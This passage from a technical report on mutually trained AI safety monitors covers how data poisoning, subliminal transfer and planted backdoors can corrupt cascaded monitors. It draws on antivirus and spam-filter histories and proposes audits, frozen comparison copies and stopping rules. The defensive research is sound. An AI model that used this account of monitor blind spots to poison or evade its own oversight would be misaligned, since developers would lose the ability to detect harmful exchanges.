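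It is unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* links the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. Dubiński and colleagues used LoRA throughout. They say that the strength of transfer depends heavily on the setup and that they have not established how much transfer matters in production.

Using a different base model may also offer less protection than these results suggest. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning into an attack that worked regardless of which model wrote the data and which model trained on it. The attack survived 11 defences that inspect or alter the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. They recommend also examining a model's internals and auditing it after training.

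The risk for monitors is probably greatest when one language model writes training examples or explanations for another that shares its base model. A monitor that only labels users' exchanges has much less opportunity to pass on hidden traits. Fine-tuning E from a different base model from the one the probe reads should reduce the risk further.

### Limits on each source's share

A developer can cap how much of the training data comes from any one account. In Carlini's experiments, attacks succeeded more often with more planted data, so a cap should help, but they often worked even with the smallest amount tested. If no account can supply more than 100 of a million exchanges, an attacker needs ten accounts to plant 0.1%. The cap therefore gives little protection where accounts are easy to get. It may also exclude useful examples if a few accounts send many of the genuine harmful requests.

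Developers can also compare what models learn from different data sources. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) train a separate teacher model on each source's data, combine the teachers' predictions to write new answers, and train a new student model on those answers. Their stricter rules for combining predictions keep only what all the teachers support.

In one test, four teacher models learned to recognise users' intentions, and one to three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. The final students recognised users' intentions 86.4–87.5% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the base model, and gave bad advice in only 2.5–5.0% of their medical answers.

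Requiring every teacher to agree can discard useful behaviour. When three of four teachers taught a harmless habit, unanimity removed it from all 128 test answers, while a rule that required three teachers to agree kept it in 104. But under the three-teacher rule, the number of bad medical answers out of 80 rose from 1 with one bad teacher to 13 with two and 36 with three. A developer of monitors would face the same trade-off, because a new jailbreak may appear in only one source, and a strict rule would discard what the monitor could learn from that source.

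The method also requires training a separate model for each source, and Narang and colleagues point out that it fails if one attacker poses as several sources. Two monitors that have learned from each other's labels create a related problem, because they no longer count as separate sources.

### Fixed anchor labels

Carlini's experiments suggest that having more anchor labels can help, but not reliably. This table shows how many of eight attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10 with 0.1% of the unlabelled data poisoned:

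| Training method | 40 labels | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| UDA | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| FixMatch | 7 | 7 | 7 |

On a second dataset, of house numbers, more labels made little difference to any of the three methods. Each cell covers only eight attempts, so small differences are unreliable, but FixMatch clearly remained vulnerable even when people had labelled 8% of the CIFAR-10 images.

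Anchor labels help most if they include examples of the attack. Suppose an attacker plants 1,000 exchanges in a million and people label a random 4,000. About four of the planted exchanges would get a correct label, and up to 996 could still have a wrong one. If the attacker planted only 100, the anchors would have a two-in-three chance of including none. Giving the anchors more weight in training would not help with an attack they don't contain.

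### Separate partitions and a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes the defence with the clearest guarantee. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of *k* partitions, the developer trains a separate classifier on each partition, and the classifiers vote. One planted example can change only one partition, and therefore only one vote.

If *n*₁ classifiers choose the winning label, *n*₂ choose the other, and ties go to the winning label, the verdict cannot change unless the attacker adds or removes more than

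(*n*₁ − *n*₂)/2

training examples, rounded down. Suppose that 34 of 50 classifiers call an exchange harmful, 16 call it harmless, and the developer treats ties as harmful. The lead is 18 votes. Nine planted examples could at most produce a 25–25 tie, so the exchange still counts as harmful. A tenth could change the result to 24–26. If ties counted as harmless, the guarantee would cover only eight planted examples.

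*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee holds whatever the planted examples contain, even if they create a backdoor. But splitting the data lowers accuracy a lot, because each classifier learns from so little of it. On CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, the vote was right on 70.2% of images, and for half of all test images it was both right and guaranteed against nine changes. Nine changes are 0.018% of the training set, far below the 0.1% that Carlini planted. With 250 partitions, accuracy fell to 55.7% and the guarantee fell to five changes. Easier tasks allow stronger guarantees. On handwritten digits, 1,200 partitions gave 95.9% accuracy and protection against 448 changes.

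Protecting a monitor against 1,000 planted exchanges in a million would require a lead of 2,000 votes, and so at least 2,000 classifiers, each trained on about 500 exchanges. If one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, each classifier would train on half a harmful exchange on average, which is far too little to learn from. The developer would therefore need a pool with a much higher share of harmful exchanges.

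Levine and Feizi also tested a semi-supervised version in which each classifier is trained on all the unlabelled examples but only its own partition's labels. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 partitions, it was 89.0% accurate, and for half of the images its prediction withstood 392 changed labels. However, this version assumes that the attacker changes only labels, whereas Carlini's attack poisons the unlabelled examples.

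*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves on the original method's guarantees by using each small partition to train several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is right, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence when the classifiers learn from as little data as possible. Both methods might therefore suit monitors built on pretrained models, which often need relatively few examples.

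Mutual training would break the guarantee unless the developer kept the partitions separate. If a planted exchange corrupts one classifier and that classifier labels data for the others, a single exchange can influence many votes. Each partition would need its own probe and its own compute-intensive monitor, both trained only on that partition's data and labels. Fifty probes would still need very little compute, but running fifty compute-intensive monitors would multiply the largest part of the compute by fifty. The developer could use less compute by keeping one such monitor fixed and letting it label data for all fifty probes. One planted exchange could still affect only one probe, but the fixed monitor could not learn from the probes.

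The developer could also assign each account to a single partition, so that all its exchanges go to the same classifier. A verdict with an 18-vote lead would then withstand nine malicious accounts, however many exchanges each one sent. This addresses a weakness that Narang's group point out in guarantees that count individual examples, since a malicious source can corrupt everything it contributes. But an attacker with enough accounts could still reach most of the partitions.

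## Records from deployed filters, and how to audit a pair of monitors

A vote among classifiers protects against planted data only while the classifiers learn separately. Antivirus engines became less independent when competing companies began to use one another's verdicts, and spam filters have long learned from user reports, which spammers can also send. Developers of AI monitors can learn from both histories but would still have to audit their own pair of monitors directly.

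### Antivirus engines that changed their verdicts together

VirusTotal scans submitted files with dozens of antivirus engines and shares the results with security companies. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues took 14,423 files that users first submitted on 31 August 2018 and had 65 engines rescan them daily for more than a year.

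The engines changed their verdicts about 2.6 million times, though they soon reversed most of these changes. In one group of six engines, each pair gave nearly identical series of verdicts for 98% of files on average. The similarity within some smaller groups was easy to explain. For example, ZoneAlarm uses Kaspersky's engine, and AVG and Avast had merged. Zhu and colleagues suggest treating the engines in such a group as "redundant votes" and giving each one less weight.

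The researchers also counted how often an engine changed a verdict within a week of another engine making the same change. By this measure, AegisLab and F-Secure were among the engines that followed others most. But those two also changed their verdicts more often than any other engine, so some of the matches were probably coincidences. The researchers add that two engines may react to the same outside blacklist at different speeds without copying each other.

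Engines can also share an error without exchanging labels. Zhu's group made 80 new versions of two harmless programs with obfuscation tools, which scramble a program's code. Malware authors use these tools to avoid detection, but software companies also use them to protect their code from copying. About three-quarters of the engines flagged some of the 80 harmless files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. Hardly any engine flagged another 156 harmless programs that the group had recompiled without obfuscation. Many engines had apparently learned the same shortcut of treating obfuscation itself as a sign of malware.

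### Harmless files with a planted label

A German computer magazine tested more directly whether labels spread, as described in *On the way to better testing*, a post on Securelist, the research site of the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab. The magazine created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to label it malicious and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 engines flagged it.

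Kaspersky then repeated the test with 20 harmless files, ten of which it falsely labelled as malicious. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies flagged the falsely labelled files. The other ten files could have served as a control group, but the post gives no results for them.

Kaspersky's rival ESET criticized the test in *Kaspersky, Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), which pointed out that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files and that one had merely called them "suspicious". Some engines also use broad rules that could have flagged the files without any copying. Kaspersky accepted this explanation for some of the flags but thought other engines' verdicts had clearly influenced the rest.

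ESET also mentions a report that at least two engines later flagged another harmless program built with the same compiler and settings. It asks whether those engines had adopted a new rule because of Kaspersky's false labels. If so, the error had spread from the planted files to similar ones, as it would in a trained monitor.

Antivirus companies had a strong incentive to copy each other's detections. Magazines often tested antivirus products on hundreds of thousands of files, too many to check by hand, so testers counted many files as malicious because several engines flagged them. A company that correctly ignored a false alarm would then score worse than rivals that repeated it. A developer who tested each monitor against the other's labels would create the same incentive.

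Another Russian company, Dr.Web, ran a test without planting a label. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company sent a testing laboratory two harmless files, slightly modified, and told it they were harmless. He said seven products flagged the files at once and half of all the products flagged them a week later, although Dr.Web never did. This suggests that an ordinary false alarm can spread the same way as a planted one. But the test used only two files, and the account relies on the memory of a competitor's chief executive.

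Kaspersky and ESET largely settled their argument in Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, where a researcher from each company agreed that other engines' verdicts are a good starting point for analysing a file but should not replace checking it.

### The sabotage allegations of 2015

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees had accused Kaspersky Lab of tricking rivals, including Microsoft, AVG and Avast, into flagging harmless files. They said Kaspersky's engineers would insert bad code into a common program and send the altered file to VirusTotal anonymously. Rival engines would flag the altered file, and some would then flag the original program too because the two looked similar.

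Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied this, saying that an unknown source had uploaded bad files to VirusTotal in 2012 and that the company was itself among the victims. Its chief executive called the allegations false in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (Kaspersky, 2015). Two weeks later, when Reuters asked about emails it had obtained from anonymous sources, Kaspersky Lab questioned whether the emails were genuine and repeated its denial.

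Someone did carry out attacks of this kind. In March 2013, many customers complained that Microsoft's antivirus program had quarantined a piece of printer software. Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's antimalware research, took about six hours to work out that this happened because the software closely resembled an altered copy that Microsoft had earlier classified as malicious. Over the next few months, his team found thousands of harmless files that someone had altered in this way. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the attack on the printer software.

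Microsoft's label for the altered copy was arguably correct, since the copy did contain bad code. The attack therefore resembles the clean-label poisoning that Fendley and colleagues describe, and a person checking the labels one by one might have found nothing wrong. The harm occurred because the engine generalised from the altered copy to the original file.

Security executives told Reuters that false alarms had become much less of a problem by 2015, partly because companies no longer accepted rivals' verdicts so readily. AVG had received waves of bad samples for about four years, which stopped after it installed special filters and improved its engine. Neither account includes figures, so it is hard to tell how much each change helped.

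The most important difference for AI monitors is the type of error. The planted files caused false alarms, and customers complain when antivirus software disables their printer. When an AI monitor misses a harmful exchange, the user who wanted the harmful answer has no reason to complain, so the mistake could last much longer.

Antivirus companies can also exchange verdicts on identical files and run a file to see what it does. Monitors rarely see the same long conversation twice, and people may disagree about whether a conversation is harmful. But a developer who owns both monitors can record which one produced each label, which makes errors much easier to trace and undo.

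### Spammers who vote "not spam"

Gmail's spam filter has learned partly from its own verdicts. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, explains that Google counted how much spam came from each sender's address and domain. Some of the counts were based on users clicking "Report Spam" or "Not Spam", and the rest on automatic classification. If a source's reputation fell low enough, Gmail immediately labelled its messages as spam.

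Users report only the filter's mistakes, and many never report anything. If fewer than half of the recipients reported a new kind of spam, and Google treated every unreported message as legitimate, most copies would enter the training data with the wrong label. To reduce this problem, Taylor and colleagues used several rules of thumb to choose training messages, but they do not give details.

Spammers learned to exploit the reports by using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam, which let the senders continue for longer. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) documented this in four months of votes at a large webmail provider. Its detection method identified 1.1 million accounts that spammers might have taken over, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%.

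In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) reports at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam classifier between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. In each case, spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. Bursztein does not say whether any of the attempts changed what the filter let through, so this is good evidence that attackers try this but not that they succeed. In an experiment on a much smaller scale, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages.

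The spammers wanted to cause misses, so in that respect spam filters resemble AI monitors more closely than antivirus engines do. But the spammers supplied false labels directly. In mutual training, an attacker supplies only requests and the monitors supply the labels, unless the developer also trains on user feedback. Recipients also dislike spam, and some report it. Spam is so common that even a small random sample of email contains plenty of it, whereas a random sample of AI traffic may contain no harmful exchanges.

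### The misses that a cascade never labels

In a cascade, the expensive monitor never labels what the cheap one misses. This selection gap closely resembles Gmail's problem with unreported spam.

In the running example, suppose the developer sets a low threshold for C, so that it forwards 50,000 of a million exchanges (5%, close to the 5.5% that Anthropic's probe escalated). C forwards 980 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges and passes the other 20. E can find only the harmful exchanges that C forwarded, so if the developer uses E's labels to measure C's miss rate, the result is zero. It would still be zero if C had passed 500 harmful exchanges.

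The developer could leave the 950,000 unforwarded exchanges out of the training data, but then C learns nothing about its misses. If the developer includes them as harmless examples, C trains on 20 wrong labels.

Retraining can widen the gap even when all of E's labels are correct. Suppose that 5,010 of the forwarded exchanges are requests for fiction, and only ten of those are harmful. C may learn that requests for fiction are nearly always harmless and stop forwarding them. In the next million exchanges, C forwards 5,000 fewer harmless exchanges, and the cascade finds about 1% less harm. This looks like a clear improvement, but E now labels no requests for fiction. If attackers notice and switch to fiction, the developer will see the number of detected attacks fall.

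Google's *Rules of Machine Learning* recommends delivering a random 1% of all messages, even if the spam filter would block them, and using them as training data. A filter that blocked 75% of spam would still block at least 74%.

An AI developer doesn't have to let anything harmful through, because it can send E a random sample of the exchanges that C did not forward. A 1% sample is 9,500 exchanges, which adds 19% to E's workload. When C trains on them, each should count 100 times, because it represents 100 unforwarded exchanges. Google gives the same advice for any data that a developer samples at a known rate.

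The sample closes the gap slowly. It contains an average of 0.2 of the 20 harmful exchanges that C passed, so the developer would find about one for every five million exchanges. If E wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless exchanges, it also raises about 28 false alarms per sample, so a person would have to check E's flags before C trained on them. The sample reveals only the misses that E can detect, so the developer needs labels from people to find harmful exchanges that both monitors miss.

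### Counting what both monitors miss

If monitors E and C run in parallel, and E wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless exchanges and C 1%, about 986,000 of the million exchanges get no flag from either. The developer wants to know whether 20 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges get past both monitors, as would happen if their errors were independent, or 80, as would happen with an error correlation of 0.5.

The obvious audit is to have people review a random sample of unflagged exchanges. Google's advice that 10,000 examples are enough to measure a filter's performance quite accurately assumes that the filter's targets are reasonably common. Here, 10,000 reviews would turn up 0.2 harmful exchanges on average if the pair misses 20, and 0.8 if it misses 80. The reviewers would find nothing 82% of the time in the first case and 44% of the time in the second, so finding nothing is weak evidence that the pair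 misses 20 rather than 80. Even with about 300 joint misses, they would still find nothing 5% of the time.

The alternative is to test the pair on exchanges that people already know to be harmful. The table shows how many joint misses a developer should expect to find with each method:

| Audit | Pair misses 20 in 1,000 | Pair misses 80 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random unflagged exchanges | 0.2 | 0.8 |
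| 150,000 random unflagged exchanges | 3 | 12 |
| 500 known harmful exchanges | 10 | 40 |

With 150,000 random reviews, the developer could conclude that the worse case was true if seven or more exchanges were harmful, and would be wrong less than 5% of the time whichever case was true. The reviews would take 2,500 hours at one minute each. With 500 known cases, the developer could easily tell the two pairs apart, because the number of joint misses would usually be between 4 and 16 for the better pair and between 28 and 52 for the worse one.

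The known cases are so much more efficient because none of them are harmless, but they cover only known kinds of harm. Suppose that 940 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges in live traffic belong to known kinds, of which the pair misses 2%, and that the other 60 use a new technique that neither monitor recognises. The pair then misses 79 exchanges. A test on 500 known cases would still find about ten joint misses, which gives an estimate of only 20 misses in live traffic.

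The known cases should come from user complaints, outside investigations or earlier attacks, because the exchanges that the current monitors flagged don't include any that both monitors missed.

If the two monitors' misses are independent, an auditor can estimate how many harmful exchanges both miss from the overlap in their detections, without human review of unflagged traffic. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population in the same way, by catching animals twice and counting how many they catch both times. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful exchanges, of which E catches 900, C catches 800 and both catch 720. The estimated total is 900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000, which is correct. Together the monitors catch 980, so both miss the other 20.

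But the method assumes that the monitors' errors are independent. If they both miss the same 80, they both catch 780, and the estimated total is only 923. They have caught 920 between them, so the developer would conclude that they both miss only three, and the pair with more shared errors would look better.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly mark one harmless exchange in 1,000 as harmful, a sample of 10,000 will produce about ten such errors, far more than the 0.2 or 0.8 real cases. A second person can quickly check every exchange that the first marks as harmful. Finding the harmful exchanges that the first reviewer missed would take much more work, so the developer could instead mix known harmful cases into the sample and count how many the reviewers catch.

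### Reviewing disagreements

People find harmful exchanges much faster if they review the exchanges that only one monitor flags. In the example with independent errors, there are about 13,200 of these in a million exchanges, and 260 of them are harmful. A random 1,000 of them would contain about 20 harmful exchanges, compared with one in a random 1,000 from ordinary traffic.

These reviews also show how useful each monitor's flags would be for training the other. Of the roughly 3,150 exchanges that only E flags, 180 (5.7%) are harmful, compared with 80 (0.8%) of the roughly 10,000 that only C flags. Training E on all of C's flags would teach it roughly 125 false alarms for every correction. The developer could instead have people check C's flags and train E only on the confirmed ones.

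Cases where the two monitors disagree are a good source of anchor labels, but they can't be used to count joint misses, because the monitors agree when both miss something. A drop in disagreements isn't a reliable sign of progress either, because disagreements also drop when one monitor copies the other's mistakes.

### Fresh attacks that stay out of training

Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, can look for new kinds of harm that an existing test set leaves out. They should attack the two monitors together, because a system can be easier to break than separate tests of its parts suggest, as Alotaibi and Ahmed found with other safeguards.

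The developer must keep these attacks out of everything the monitors learn from. This takes some care if the red team works on the live system, because its requests will enter the same pool as other traffic and receive pseudo-labels. The developer also has to split the results between training and test data by technique. If red-teamers write 50 versions of one trick, and 25 go into the training data and 25 into the test, the test will only measure whether the monitors have learned that trick.

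A test set becomes less useful each time the developer uses it to choose between versions of a monitor, so red-teamers have to keep supplying new attacks. Google similarly advises testing a model on data from after its training period. Testing monitors on later attacks is also useful because those attacks may exploit weaknesses that mutual training created.

Red-teaming is most useful for comparing two versions of the pair against the same attacks. It does not show how much harm gets through in live traffic. If 5% of a skilled team's attacks succeed, the rate among ordinary users could be much lower, and a determined criminal might succeed more often than the team.

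### A frozen copy for comparison

The developer can make that comparison by saving a copy of each monitor before mutual training begins. Bursztein similarly recommends running a new abuse classifier on live traffic alongside the old one before relying on it. The most informative exchanges are those that the saved pair flags and the current pair lets through.

Suppose that mutual training has raised the number of joint misses from 20 to 80, because the pair now misses 60 harmful exchanges it used to catch. It has also removed 5,940 false alarms, so the current pair lets through 6,000 exchanges that the frozen pair would have flagged. If the developer runs the frozen pair on a random tenth of the traffic, people will have about 600 of these to review, about six of them harmful. The chance of finding none is about one in 400, whereas 10,000 random reviews would miss the problem nearly half the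 time. The extra cost is about a tenth of what the developer already spends on running E, since a second copy of C costs almost nothing.

A frozen copy also makes the test on known cases more sensitive, because the developer can run both pairs on the same cases and count the changes. Suppose the frozen pair misses 10 of the 500 cases and the current pair misses 18. If each pair had been tested on a different set of 500, the difference could easily be chance. But suppose that, on the same 500, the current pair newly misses 11 cases and newly catches three. If changes in either direction were equally likely, 11 or more of the 14 changes would be new misses only 3% of the time.

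Some changes are unrelated to mutual training. Two monitors trained on the same data can differ because of random choices during training, and Google advises checking first that a model shows little difference when compared with itself. Attacks and users also change over time. The developer can therefore use a third pair as a control, retraining it on the same schedule but only with anchor labels. If that pair loses the same 60 exchanges, the pseudo-labels probably did not cause the loss.

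Comparing the current pair with the frozen pair cannot reveal mistakes that both make. As attackers develop new techniques, the frozen pair will miss more of them, and the comparison will increasingly overstate how well the current pair performs. The developer can add a newer copy every few months but should keep the original, because damage that builds up slowly may be too small to notice between one version and the next.

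### Calibrated escalation

A developer can also choose more carefully which exchanges to send to the expensive monitor. Many cascades forward the ones the probe is uncertain about, so they never forward its confident mistakes. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) instead train a second probe to predict whether the expensive monitor would do better than the first probe.

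For each labelled training example, they calculate

*v* = *e* − *c*,

where *e* is the probability that the expensive monitor gives to the correct label and *c* is the probability that the safety probe gives to it. If the probe is confidently wrong and the expensive monitor is right, *v* is close to 1. If both are equally wrong, *v* is 0. The second probe learns to predict *v* from the monitored model's activations, and the cascade forwards an exchange if the prediction is above a threshold.

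They choose the threshold using a separate set of labelled examples, the calibration set. They fix a target, such as an error rate of at most 20%, and test a list of candidate thresholds in a fixed order. For each one, they use a statistical test to calculate how likely such good results would be if the true error rate were above the target. They stop at the first threshold that fails the test, then pick the one that forwards the fewest exchanges from those that passed. The procedure guarantees that the chosen threshold misses the target at most 10% of the time. A developer can instead cap the share of exchanges that the cascade forwards and look for the best accuracy within that cap.

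Pona's group tested this on conversations that McKenzie and colleagues had used to evaluate probes, with a 27-billion-parameter language model as the expensive monitor. When the cascade could forward up to 35% of exchanges, it was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than a cascade that forwarded exchanges based on uncertainty. The second probe predicted *v* only roughly, and the rank correlation between its predictions and the true values was 0.33.

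The statistical test made the choice of threshold much more reliable. The researchers divided their data at random 500 times and set a target of 80% accuracy. Their method picked a threshold that fell short on new data in 5.6% of trials, compared with 43.6% when they accepted any threshold that reached 80% on the calibration set. But the method forwarded 45% of exchanges on average instead of 21%, and in about a third of trials no threshold was guaranteed to meet the target.

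The guarantee depends on conditions that a live pair of monitors may not meet:

- The calibration examples must come from the same distribution as the traffic. Attackers who change their methods break this assumption.
- The calibration labels must be correct. If the developer used E's verdicts instead, every joint miss would count as a correct answer.
- The guarantee covers overall accuracy, which is meaningful on balanced data like that used in the tests but reveals little about missed harm in live traffic.

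A developer could instead set a target for the miss rate among harmful exchanges. To show with 90% confidence that the cascade misses at most 2% of them, the developer would need at least 114 harmful calibration examples, all caught by the cascade. Collecting that many from random traffic would take about 114,000 human labels.

Each round of mutual training also changes both monitors, so a guarantee for the old pair does not apply to the new one. The developer would have to retrain the second probe and repeat the calibration on examples that neither monitor had trained on. Even with calibrated escalation, the developer would still need a random sample, because exchanges below the threshold get no expensive label.

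### When to stop the loop

The developer should decide before the first round which results will end mutual training, because each new version will probably look better on some measure. The main reason to stop is that the current pair misses more harmful exchanges than the frozen pair on the same known cases or fresh attacks. This has to outweigh fewer false alarms, higher overall accuracy and closer agreement between the monitors, all of which can occur while coverage shrinks.

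Such a result will sometimes occur by chance. If a developer checks after each of 20 rounds, and each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. After a first bad result, the developer can sensibly pause training and repeat the test on a new set of harmful cases. If both tests have to fail, the chance of stopping by mistake over 20 rounds falls to about 5%.

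The developer should also run the comparison separately for each kind of harm, because a pair could improve on fraud and get worse on weapons without any change in its average. Small categories will produce more chance results, so the developer should also run a second test on them before stopping for good.

Stopping at once is justified if reviewers find several harmful exchanges that the frozen pair flags but the current pair misses, and these exchanges share an odd phrase or format or come from linked accounts. An attacker may have planted a backdoor, and waiting for statistical confirmation would give the attacker another round. The defences against poisoning described earlier can help trace the planted examples.

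The loop should also end if the monitors agree more after each round but catch no more of the known cases or fresh attacks. They are then probably just copying each other, and further rounds carry the same risks but are unlikely to improve them.

After stopping training because of lost coverage or suspected poisoning, the developer should restore the last pair that passed the tests and set aside all pseudo-labels from later rounds. If those labels stay in the training data, the next version could learn the same mistakes. The restored monitors can keep checking traffic while people review the suspect labels.
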